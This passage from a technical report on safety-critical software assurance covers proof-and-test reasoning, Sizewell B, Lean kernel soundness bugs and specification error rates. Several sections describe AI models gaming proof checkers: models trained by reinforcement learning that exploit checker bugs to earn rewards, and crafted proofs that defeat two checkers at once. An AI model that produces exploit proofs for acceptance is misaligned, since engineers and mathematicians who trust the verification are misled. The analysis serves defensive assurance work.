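In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example, the doubt is 12% with either leg alone and 4.5% with both. They call the example reasonably plausible and describe the link between the specification and the oracle as positive, but the probabilities they print make the link negative. Their assessor thinks the oracle has a 71% chance of being right if the specification is wrong, but only a 38% chance if the specification is right, which is hard to justify. With a positive link of the same size, their formula gives a doubt of about 9% with both legs, so the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

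### When good news lowers confidence

Evidence that looks entirely favourable can make an assessor less confident. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the assessor is 99.6% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³. The system then passes all 17,921 tests, and the assessor's confidence drops to 66.8%.

This happens because the assessor expected some failures. If the specification is correct, their prior beliefs imply a pfd of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, or about seven failures in that many tests. The chance of seeing none was below 1% with a working oracle, but a wrong oracle would certainly report none. Seeing no failures therefore raises the probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. The assessor also believes that a wrong oracle often accompanies a wrong specification, and that a wrong specification usually means a bad system.

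A successful proof can do similar damage to a good test record:

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ | Probability that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Proof only | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 successful tests only | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

Either leg alone raises confidence, but adding the proof to the tests increases the doubt nearly ninetyfold. In this example, the assessor thought only about one program in a hundred would be perfect, so fewer than one in a hundred would pass verification against a correct specification. Every program would pass against a wrong one, so an accepted proof multiplies the odds of a wrong specification by roughly a hundred. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, so the tests offer no protection and the pfd is probably above 10⁻³.

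With no tests, the proof does more good than harm because it makes many bad systems less likely. After 10,006 successful tests, those systems are already very unlikely if the oracle works, so the proof can do little more good. Littlewood and Wright emphasise that the tests first reduce confidence in the specification. This effect seems minor, since in their own figures the tests raise the doubt about the specification only from 0.03% to 0.04%, and the proof then raises it to 3.7%.

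They take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these, and they concede that some of the inputs look unrealistic. The rule that a wrong specification accepts every program also exaggerates the effect, because a specification with an overly strict limit, for instance, would reject many acceptable programs. But the mechanism is real. Under the faulty environment model, for example, a valve controller that does nothing passes verification. If a proof succeeds on software that an engineer expected to be faulty, the engineer has reason to check the specification before trusting the proof. One way is to put a deliberate fault in the program and see whether verification fails.

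Tests cannot have this effect on a claim of perfection. In Littlewood and Wright's network a perfect system passes every test, so

P(perfect | no failures) = P(perfect) / P(no failures),

which is never smaller than P(perfect). For claims about a pfd, they found no case in which successful tests lowered confidence when added to a proof that had raised it. In one case, though, 19,921 successful tests raised it only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

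### Choosing a second leg

Whether a proof and a set of tests share a doubt depends largely on how the testers work.

| Source of doubt | Does it affect the proof? | Does it affect the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood requirements | Yes | Yes, if the testers share the misunderstanding |
| Mistake in writing the formal specification | Yes | Only if the oracle comes from that specification |
| Wrong assumption about the sensor or valve | Yes | Yes with simulated equipment; less so with real equipment in realistic conditions |
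| Soundness bug in the proof checker | Yes | No |
| Compiler or processor fault | Yes, if the proof covers only source code | Only if the tests run on something other than the installed system |
| Too few tests | No | Yes |
| Test demands that occur in the wrong proportions | No | Yes |

The easiest way to build a test oracle for verified software is to generate it from the formal specification, but then any doubt about the specification affects both the proof and the tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood instead have testers judge outputs against the engineering requirements. For the valve, testers could work from the vessel's actual pressure limits, hot and cold, without seeing the formal specification. They could also run some tests with the real sensor in freezing conditions. These tests would be slower, so testers would run fewer of them and the statistical doubt would be larger, but the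 tests could expose errors that a proof cannot.

Checking the same proof with a second proof checker helps only with soundness bugs. Doubt about whether people have misunderstood what the system is for is the hardest to keep from affecting both legs. In *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), a study group of the British Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations attributed a high proportion of serious design faults to such misunderstandings. If people with the same background write the requirements, the specification and the tests, the two legs may share much more than 1% doubt.

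### Sizewell B

The primary protection system at Sizewell B had a two-legged argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe one leg as evidence about the quality of the development process and the other as direct evaluation of the finished software, with expert judgement in both, so the legs were not simply a proof and a set of tests. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the software to operate without an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing.

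Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, cites a figure of 250 person-years for the evaluation of about 100,000 lines of code. Reviewers read the documents and code, and traced each requirement to its implementation. Analysts examined the code without running it (static analysis). They also checked that the program in the machine matched its source code, which addresses the doubt about the compiler. Engineers ran the system on randomly generated sequences of plant conditions. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations reported that the static analysis was harder because the designers had made the software highly configurable for reuse in future plants.

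Bishop and colleagues report that the regulators accepted the reduced claim of 10⁻³ on qualitative evidence, such as the quality of production and the static analysis. Statistically representative testing supported 10⁻³ with high confidence, but it took place only after the reactor was licensed. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) explain in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* that the inputs for such testing must be ones the plant could produce and must also match the operational profile.

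Sizewell B shows that a regulator will accept a number from a multi-legged argument, but it doesn't show how to calculate one. Bishop and colleagues found no clear answer to how confident the assessor was in 10⁻³, or how confident the regulator needed to be. The Advisory Committee's study group later discussed a rule that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable, to match the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted the confidence rule by 2011. The nuclear principles reissued in 2006 require good production, and also require an independent team to check the finished software and assess the test programme. If assessors find a weakness in production, the principles call for compensating measures aimed at that weakness.

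## How likely it is that an accepted proof is unsound

Assessors usually worry least about the proof checker. In 2009 Rushby put the chance that a prover is unsound at about 10⁻⁵, and in the valve example the doubt about the proof was a hundredth of the doubt about the specification or the model. Rushby's experience was with proofs people had written in good faith. By 2026 AI models were writing proofs millions of lines long, and researchers had begun using such AI models to search the checkers for soundness bugs, with considerable success.

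### How a kernel checks a proof

*The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the two main designs of proof assistants. In HOL Light, a theorem is a special kind of value that other code can obtain only by calling a few trusted functions, each of which applies one rule of logic. In Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), the search for a proof produces a written certificate, which the kernel then checks. Anyone can store the certificate and check it again with a different program. Neither design guarantees soundness, because a single wrong rule in the trusted part can make the system accept a false theorem.

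In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If the kernel has confirmed that f is such a function and that a is a proof of A, it accepts f applied to a as a proof of B. In the same way, it calculates the type of every part of the certificate from the types of that part's components, then compares the final type with the statement the proof is supposed to establish. For the valve's invariant, the certificate would contain a proof that it holds at the start, a function that turns a proof for one cycle into a proof for the next, and a use of the induction rule to join them.

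Most of these steps are simple, but two of the kernel's jobs are hard. It has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are, which may take a long calculation. It also has to check that each new inductive type is safely defined and generate an induction rule for it. Users define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The natural numbers, for instance, are built from zero and "add one". A mistake in either job can allow a proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof. Every other statement follows from False, so one such bug is enough to "prove" any theorem.

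An accepted proof also depends on things outside the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference, a check mark in Lean's editor means that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and its imports. A false axiom in any of those files could make the proof worthless. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones.

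For a long calculation, a user can have Lean compile and run a program and accept the output as an extra axiom, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. The kernel also relies on the GMP library for arithmetic on large numbers and on Lean's runtime to manage memory. A Lean file can run arbitrary programs while Lean processes it, so a malicious file could tamper with a kernel in the same process. Comparator, which Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs, avoids this by exporting the certificate to a file with no runnable code and checking it separately. The user then has to trust the export format and the program that reads it.

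The logic must also be consistent. Mathematicians have shown that Lean's is, provided that standard set theory is consistent with the existence of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets.

### Buggy checkers and false theorems

A checker is much more likely to contain a soundness bug than a particular accepted proof is to depend on one. These two probabilities correspond to a program's probability of non-perfection and its probability of failure on demand, if each submitted proof counts as a demand. After the discoveries of 2026, an assessor should assume that a kernel as complex as Lean's or Rocq's contains at least one undiscovered soundness bug. Whether a given proof relies on such a bug depends largely on who wrote the proof and how.

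*Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a second checker for Lean, describes soundness bugs as rare and places them mostly in areas that developers tested too little because they had not thought of the possible error. An engineer writing an ordinary proof is unlikely to reach one of these areas by accident. Even then, the bug would have to allow exactly the false step that the proof needed. Once the bug is fixed, a proof that depended on it will fail when someone rechecks it with the repaired kernel.

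Rushby's estimate of 10⁻⁵ therefore still seems reasonable for proofs written in good faith. But it remains a judgement, because measuring the rate would require counting the false theorems that people have proved by accident, and hardly any are known. The estimate is also of little use for proofs from a source that is trying to get past the checker.

### The bugs found in 2026

For years, people had found about one soundness bug a year in Rocq. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False in several proof checkers. It found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and three in checkers that other developers had written for Lean.

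Lean's official kernel soon lost its clean record. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe eight soundness bugs, which Lean's developers fixed in less than eight weeks. Nanoda, in the table, is an independent checker written in Rust.

| Release that fixed it | Class of defect | What it could affect |
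|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Missing check for undefined variables in one kind of definition | Only a kernel sharing a process with malicious code |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Missing type check in nested inductive types | Comparator as well |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | Fault in the module system | Not Comparator |
| 4.33.0 | Failure to recognise that some types might be propositions | Comparator as well |
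| 4.33.0 | Clash with names that the kernel generates for its own use | Not Comparator |
| 4.34.0 (14 September) | Stored answers about equality that depended on the order of earlier queries | Specially constructed proofs; nanoda rejected the known examples |
| 4.34.0 | Failure to reject a term when the kernel could not tell whether it was a proposition | Specially constructed proofs; nanoda accepted one too |
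| 4.34.0 | Overflow in the runtime's count of references to an object | Specially constructed proofs, on checkers that use Lean's runtime |

AI models contributed to at least five of these discoveries. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A bogus proof that Ramana Kumar had produced with AI assistance revealed the second. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three, using the company's internal models.

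The bugs differ greatly in importance. The first added almost nothing to what an attacker could do, because malicious code in the same process already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The last three could not arise from ordinary source code, according to the Lean Language Reference, and matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. Version 4.34.0 also blocks builds that use GMP versions older than 6.3.0, because bugs in those versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

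A ninth defect was outside the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits reported that the compiled version of one of Lean's string functions could give a different answer from the function's logical definition. A user could combine ordinary and compiled evaluation to derive a contradiction, and from that "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the defect. The check marks in the editor looked normal, but Lean's list of axioms for the theorem included the extra axiom that compiled evaluation adds, which would have warned a user who read the list.

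### Why the counts are not a failure rate

More bugs were found in Rocq in March 2026 because someone searched it harder, not because it had become seven times less reliable. The number of bugs a search finds depends on how many there are and how much of the code it can explore, and stronger models have allowed searches to explore more. Other searches soon found eight bugs in Lean, although Stérin's results might have suggested that its official kernel was sounder than Rocq's. Some of the defective code in Lean may have been new, but much of it was probably there in March.

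A proof checker's failure rate is the number of false theorems it accepts in ordinary use divided by the number of proofs submitted. The bug counts provide neither number, and they depend on how people classify repairs. For example, the notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve kernel changes, of which five fix known soundness bugs, one fixes a possible soundness bug, and most of the rest are extra precautions.

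It is also unclear how a series of repairs should change an estimate of how many bugs remain. Each repair removes one bug, but each discovery is evidence that there were more bugs than people had thought. Ecologists have a similar problem counting fish in a lake, which they solve by catching fish twice and seeing how many turn up both times. If one search found eight bugs, a second found six, and three were the same, there would be about 8 × 6/3 = 16 bugs in total. This method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. AI models probably find the same easy bugs repeatedly, so the estimate would be too low.

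### Whether a second checker multiplies confidence

One defence is to check the certificate with several programs by different authors. In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, wrote that some independent kernel had caught every soundness bug in the Lean 4 kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* claims more generally that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

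Four months after de Moura wrote, Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it. So did a version of nanoda that was a week out of date, according to de Moura's later account, quoted by forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean failed to check one part of an inductive type, and the old nanoda checked that part but missed a different kind of error. The proof put an expression that nanoda would wrongly accept in the part that Lean did not check.

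Kumar published the proof on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their own bug, which someone else had reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that his AI model had seen the earlier report.

If two checkers each wrongly accepted a random one in a thousand bad proofs, independently, both would accept one in a million. That estimate doesn't apply to the Collatz proof, which was not a random bad proof. Someone who wants to defeat two checkers can look for a bug in each and write one proof that exploits both, so both can fail even if their bugs are independent. Assuming the bugs can be combined, an attacker with an independent 50% chance of finding a usable bug in each of five checkers would defeat all five about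 3% of the time. If the chance were 90% for each, the attacker would succeed about 59% of the time.

The checkers are not fully independent either. Lean4lean, the checker described in the paper of that name, is written in Lean and had the same inductive-type bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. In September a bogus proof exploited a check missing from both Lean and nanoda, although nanoda's author wrote that checker separately and in another language. Lean's developers believe lean4lean did not have this bug. As with pairs of protection systems, some cases are hard for every designer, and for Lean checkers these include inductive types.

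De Moura's claim may still be literally true, since some up-to-date checker seems to have rejected, or been able to reject, each known bad proof. But this protects users only if they run the right checker in the right version. A second checker is clearly worth having, since the Collatz proof needed two bugs instead of one. However, multiplying the checkers' error rates is not justified when the proof comes from a source that may be looking for their weaknesses.

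### What acceptance is worth

The effect of a strong search is easiest to see in Bayes' theorem. Let g be the probability, before anyone runs the checker, that a search has found a genuine proof. Let f be the false-acceptance chance, meaning the probability that a search without a genuine proof still ends with one that the checker accepts. If the checker always accepts genuine proofs, then

doubt after acceptance = (1 − g) × f / [g + (1 − g) × f].

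For a famous unsolved problem, g might be 1%. If f is 10⁻⁶, the doubt is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ divided by about 0.01, or roughly 10⁻⁴. If f is 10⁻², the doubt is 0.0099/0.0199, or about one half.

| Prior chance of a genuine proof | f = 10⁻⁶ | f = 10⁻⁴ | f = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The chance that a checker accepts at least one bad proof depends on how many it is given. Suppose it accepts one bad proof in a million. If someone submits a single bad proof, the chance that it passes is 10⁻⁶. If a program submits 10,000 different bad proofs and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. After a million attempts, the chance is about 63%.

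Reinforcement learning can increase this risk. Developers who train AI models to write proofs often reward a model whenever the checker accepts its output, whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug. If an exploit succeeds during training, the model becomes more likely to try it again, so later attempts are no longer random draws. There is then no reason to expect f to stay near the rate for honest proofs.

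The prior matters just as much. For the valve controller, a genuine proof is easy to find, so g might be 90%. Even with f at 10⁻², the doubt about the proof is only 0.11%, and the bound on the controller's pnp rises from 0.0201 to about 0.021. But g might be only 1% for an AI's claim to have verified a large program that human experts had tried and failed to verify. With the same f, the doubt about the proof would be about one half, far more than the doubts about the specification and the model.

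A program with an unsound proof may still be correct. That is less reassuring when a model used an exploit to get the proof accepted, since it may have done so because the program was wrong.

### Stronger checks and what they leave open

One remedy is to verify the checker. Candle is a version of HOL Light with a machine-checked proof that its machine code accepts only valid theorems. If that proof is right, the kernel has no soundness bugs. The bound for a channel that may be perfect then applies to the checker itself, which is not the case for a pair of ordinary kernels.

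A verified checker still runs on a processor and an operating system that may be faulty. Its soundness proof also needs assumptions, since Gödel showed that no consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Another proof assistant had to accept that soundness proof, so some doubt remains about this second checker. That doubt is smaller, because a bug in the second checker helps a search for exploits in the verified checker only if the bug hid a real flaw there.

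Candle cannot check Lean's certificates. Lean4lean is meant to become a verified checker for Lean, but its developers had not finished verifying it by September 2026. Nested inductive types were among the last missing parts, and the bug that lean4lean shared with the official kernel was in the handling of those types. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has taken another approach with a tool that translates inductive types into simpler definitions before checking them. The tool caught both known exploits of the equality bug fixed in September.

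Testing also helps. The Lean Kernel Arena runs many checkers on the same collection of valid proofs, invalid proofs and corner cases, and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. One entry, *sonanoda*, is an experimental variant of nanoda that takes a shortcut in comparing proofs and is not intended for serious use. It rejected all 49 invalid proofs. These tests are not random draws from the bad proofs that a checker will face, because a test suite can contain only the kinds of error that somebody has already thought of. Even if they were, by the rule of three, 49 successes would only support a false-acceptance rate below about 6% at 95% confidence. The arena is good at preventing old bugs from returning and at finding bugs that one checker shares with another, but it cannot support a claim that a checker's false-acceptance rate is as low as 10⁻⁶.

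Comparator addresses other weaknesses by running the untrusted Lean code in a sandbox, exporting the certificate, and confirming that the theorem matches a statement the user supplied. Before it existed, Rute (2025) argued in a discussion among Lean users that people should feel reasonably safe using such a tool on AI-generated proofs, bounties and gigantic libraries, and that developers should treat any failure like a kernel bug. He expected the most cautious users to add external checkers. They had good reason to, because two of the five soundness bugs listed for version 4.33.0 could affect someone who used Comparator with Lean's kernel alone. If the user supplies the wrong statement, Comparator will also accept a correct proof of it.

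### A wager on an undetected false proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet 256 dollars on whether these defences would hold. The one who expects them to fail wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss the proof. The flaw can be an exploit of Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

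Both bettors expect more soundness bugs and expect AI models to exploit them. The one betting on failure argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and suspects that OpenAI's models may have found some of Lean's bugs while trying to earn rewards. The notes for version 4.34.0 attribute the discovery of the three bugs OpenAI reported to adversarial testing. The other bettor, who programs Lean's internals for a living, argues that exploits are brittle and that people can inspect a certificate in many ways without running any of its code. For example, when someone writes the bad definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

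The bet does not count an exploit that everyone spots within a day, so it is about how quickly people detect a false proof rather than how often a checker accepts one. Detection speed may be the more useful quantity for mathematics, where a few days' delay does little harm, but it is less useful for software that goes into service as soon as the checker accepts its proof. The bet cannot measure either quantity, because it will have only one outcome, and a wrong statement would settle it just as a soundness bug would.

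### The Riemann hypothesis

Two months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. A mistake in the proof would have had serious consequences. It had about 17 million lines and came without a conventional write-up.

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. It applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release: the statement must be right, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must not exploit a flaw in Lean. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported certificate. Two separate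 tools confirmed that the theorem was the one already stated in Mathlib.

Several checkers then accepted the certificate, including Lean's official kernel and two called con-leche and con-ron. These two come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Their acceptance is the most important evidence, because an exploit that worked on the ordinary kernels should fail on a verified one.

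In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checking the proof at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems, which also cover a generalised form of the hypothesis, depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind those five. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour Comparator run. Rubinstein's computers did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT obtained the same result with the sandbox on.

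Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything odd was "approximately zero", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. With a prior of 1%, a doubt below 10⁻⁴ requires a false-acceptance chance below about 10⁻⁶ for the whole set of checks. Nobody can derive such a number from the bug record, or from the kernels' agreement, for the reasons shown by the Collatz proof. The case for a very small doubt rests mainly on the verified checkers, though the shorter version also helps. It was rewritten from the original, so it could have inherited an exploit, but an exploit would be much harder to hide in 76,000 lines than in 17 million. Cheating would also not require millions of lines of number theory, since a proof of False can be short.

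Xataka reports that in 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years of work, a panel of twelve referees was only "99% certain" that the proof was correct. Hales completed a machine-checked version in 2014.

Mathematicians had not yet understood the Riemann proof by early December. Rubinstein's draft guide to it, also written with AI models, reduced the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses without fully proving any of them. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Despite the Lean community's announcement, the institute's president said that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete. The institute's rules also require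 publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. A proof that people could follow would be a second line of evidence with very different weaknesses, since it would not depend on any kernel.

No one had reported a flaw by then. If one turns up before the following September, it would appear to settle the wager, since experienced Lean users had discussed the proof and more than 48 hours had passed. Experts had also vetted the one-line Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, an advantage that checkers seldom have with software.

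## How often requirements and specifications are wrong

A software specification usually describes one system, and few people outside the project read it. The valve example used an invented figure of 10⁻² for the doubt about the specification, a hundred times the doubt about the proof. Evidence for a realistic figure comes from investigations of failed systems and from audits of collections of formal statements.

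### Two kinds of error

A requirements error is a mistake about what the system should do. Someone asks for the wrong thing or forgets a case. For example, the valve's engineers might forget that operators sometimes fill the vessel while the controller is in maintenance mode, so no requirement covers a surge at that time.

A formalisation error occurs when the requirement is right but the formula means something else. One common mistake is to write "and" where the requirement needs "if". The formula "the pressure is above 8 bar and the valve is shut" requires high pressure at all times, so no controller can satisfy it. This mistake wastes effort but is fairly safe, because the proof will fail.

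A specification satisfied vacuously is more dangerous. Suppose the formula is "if a reading is above 8 bar while the alarm is silent, the valve shuts", but in the model the alarm sounds at every reading above 8 bar. The condition never arises, so every controller meets the specification, including one that does nothing.

Mathematicians make both kinds of error too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean. In seven of the papers, the printed theorem was false because it omitted a necessary assumption. The upper bound in one theorem contains the logarithm of a number ℓ, but the paper does not say that ℓ must be at least 2. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero and the bound fails. Such an omission corresponds to an error in the requirements,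 since even a perfect translation of the printed theorem would be false.

Formalisation errors are often tiny. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem about f(1/2) whose Lean version contained "f 1/2", which in Lean means f(1) divided by 2. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a vacuous statement about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The statement required that the sequence not repeat with any smaller period, but it did not exclude zero, and every sequence trivially repeats with period zero. No sequence met the condition, so anything followed from it.

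### Studies of real failures

Robyn Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, traced the causes of 387 software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of the 197 that could have endangered a spacecraft, only three were coding mistakes. The most common causes were written requirements that didn't match what the spacecraft needed, and misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Coding mistakes were rare partly because programmers had already tested the individual modules and removed many of these mistakes before integration testing began.

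*Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) classified nearly 200 serious anomalies on seven spacecraft in flight by what triggered each one and what engineers changed in response. The anomalies often revealed requirements that nobody had known about until a rare event occurred or hardware aged. Engineers sometimes changed the documentation or operating procedures instead of the software, so a count of software repairs would miss part of the problem.

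The UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, studied a broader range of equipment in *Out of Control*, first published in 1995. It classified 34 incidents involving control systems by the stage of the system's life in which the primary cause arose.

| Primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
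| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

With only 34 incidents, the true share attributed to specification could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, even if they were a random sample. "Specification" here also covers much more than a formal specification, and not all of the systems depended on software.

Rushby has reported a similar pattern in airliners, where the known failures of the most critical software came from flawed requirements, not from mistakes in implementing them. The incidents on Flight 903 and the A340, described earlier, both fit this pattern.

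### Why a share of failures is not a probability

None of these studies gives the probability that a particular specification is wrong, because they examine only the causes of known errors or failures. To estimate that probability, an assessor needs to know what proportion of similar specifications are wrong, including those of systems that have never failed.

The share of failures caused by specifications can rise even as the software improves. Suppose half of a company's failures come from coding errors and half from specification errors. If the company then uses formal verification to eliminate every coding error, specification errors will cause all of the remaining failures, although the specifications are no worse than before.

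To convert a count of failures into a probability, an assessor needs two more numbers: how many comparable systems were in service, and what fraction of the wrong specifications among them had already caused a recorded failure. Then

P(specification wrong) ≈ failures traced to specifications / (systems in service × fraction of wrong specifications revealed).

The next table uses the 15 specification incidents from *Out of Control* as an illustration. We assume that these are all the specification incidents in some population, that each came from a different system with its own specification, that the investigators identified the causes correctly, and that the new system resembles the old ones. The population sizes and revealed fractions in the table are invented.

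| Systems in service | Half of wrong specifications revealed | One in twenty revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The results differ by a factor of a thousand, even though specifications account for 44% of incidents in each case. The fraction of wrong specifications that come to light is especially hard to determine. An error may stay hidden because the forgotten case is rare, or because the programmer happened to handle it anyway.

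The survey of certifiers that Rushby and colleagues proposed would give an error rate, because it covers a hundred systems, but that rate would be based on opinion. Supporting a figure from observation would require thorough audits of many specifications. By the rule of three, we would need about 300 comparable specifications with no errors to support a doubt of 10⁻², and about 30,000 to support the 10⁻⁴ that Rushby thought defensible for formalisation.

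### Collections with a known denominator

Benchmarks for AI systems that write proofs contain hundreds of formal statements, each with an informal description of what it should mean. An auditor can therefore calculate what fraction of the statements are wrong.

Browning's group had unusually strong safeguards. Mathematicians spent ten months writing the 50 statements by hand and then reviewed each one in depth. The group then used two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for mistakes, running Claude both before and after GPT. The models found formalisation errors in 11 statements that had passed the human review, and the team confirmed and corrected them. With a sample of 50, the underlying error rate could be from about 12% to 36%. It might be higher for harder mathematics, because 36 of the 50 theorems were in the easiest category to state.

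Two of the other benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA, pair descriptions of small programs with reference specifications in Lean. People wrote CLEVER's specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) had three AI systems write their own specifications from CLEVER's descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to the references. When a proof was impossible, the AI had to explain which specification was at fault. The CLEVER team reviewed all the reported faults in its references and accepted every one. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kafle and colleagues, 2026) instead tested both benchmarks' specifications on many automatically generated inputs, and used an AI prover to find a few more errors in VERINA.

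Li and colleagues worked from proof attempts. If their AI system flagged a statement as possibly false, it had to produce a machine-checked refutation. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh had people review miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems.

| Collection | Statements with errors | How the errors were found |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals* theorems | 11 of 50 (22%) | AI audit after human review |
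| miniF2F | About 40% of 488 | Human audit |
| CLEVER | 80 of 161 (50%) | Comparison with AI-written specifications |
| CLEVER | 17 of 161 (11%) | Automated testing |
| VERINA | 16 of 189 (8.5%) | Testing (13) and an AI prover (3) |
| FATE-X (algebra) | 6 of 100 | Machine-checked refutation |
| PutnamBench | 2 of 672 (0.3%) | Machine-checked refutation |

The two rows for CLEVER describe the same 161 specifications, so most of the difference comes from how people looked for errors. A measured rate is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the true rate. The low figures at the bottom of the table are especially incomplete, because a refutation can expose a false statement but not a true one that is too weak.

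The refutations also help separate the two kinds of error. Li and colleagues falsified 22 benchmark statements. By their descriptions, 16 were errors in formalisation or automatic translation, and in four the original mathematical claim was wrong. The other two came from deliberately faulty programs.

Some larger counts are harder to use. The FormalConjectures collection had 3,604 statements and 511 merged corrections by October 2026, but one statement may need several corrections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and found 398 machine-certified defects. Many of the versions are copies of one another, so the same defect may be counted several times. Half of the 398 were uses of unproved axioms in a single benchmark, which is a different fault from misstating a problem.

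People specifying a reactor would take more care than people writing a programming benchmark, but the *Annals* result is hard to dismiss because experts wrote those statements slowly and had them reviewed. A specification for real software is also usually longer than a theorem statement and has no published text to check against. A doubt of 10⁻² may be achievable, but this evidence does not support it for a specification that has had only one careful human review.

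### What an accepted proof adds

Residual doubt concerns specifications for which a proof has succeeded. A successful proof rules out some specification errors, since nobody can prove that a program meets an impossible specification. Sosso and colleagues' results show the size of this effect, because their AI systems also wrote programs for CLEVER's reference specifications and tried to prove them correct.

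| AI system | Accepted proofs | Accepted proofs about flawed references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 | 34 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 105 | 33 (31%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 24 (31%) |

About half of the references were flawed overall, compared with about a third of those with an accepted proof. Claude produced accepted proofs for 70 of the 80 sound references and 34 of the 81 flawed ones (including one with a faulty helper definition), so a successful proof only doubled the odds that the specification was sound. The errors that remained in references with accepted proofs tended to be the dangerous kind, which weaken the specification.

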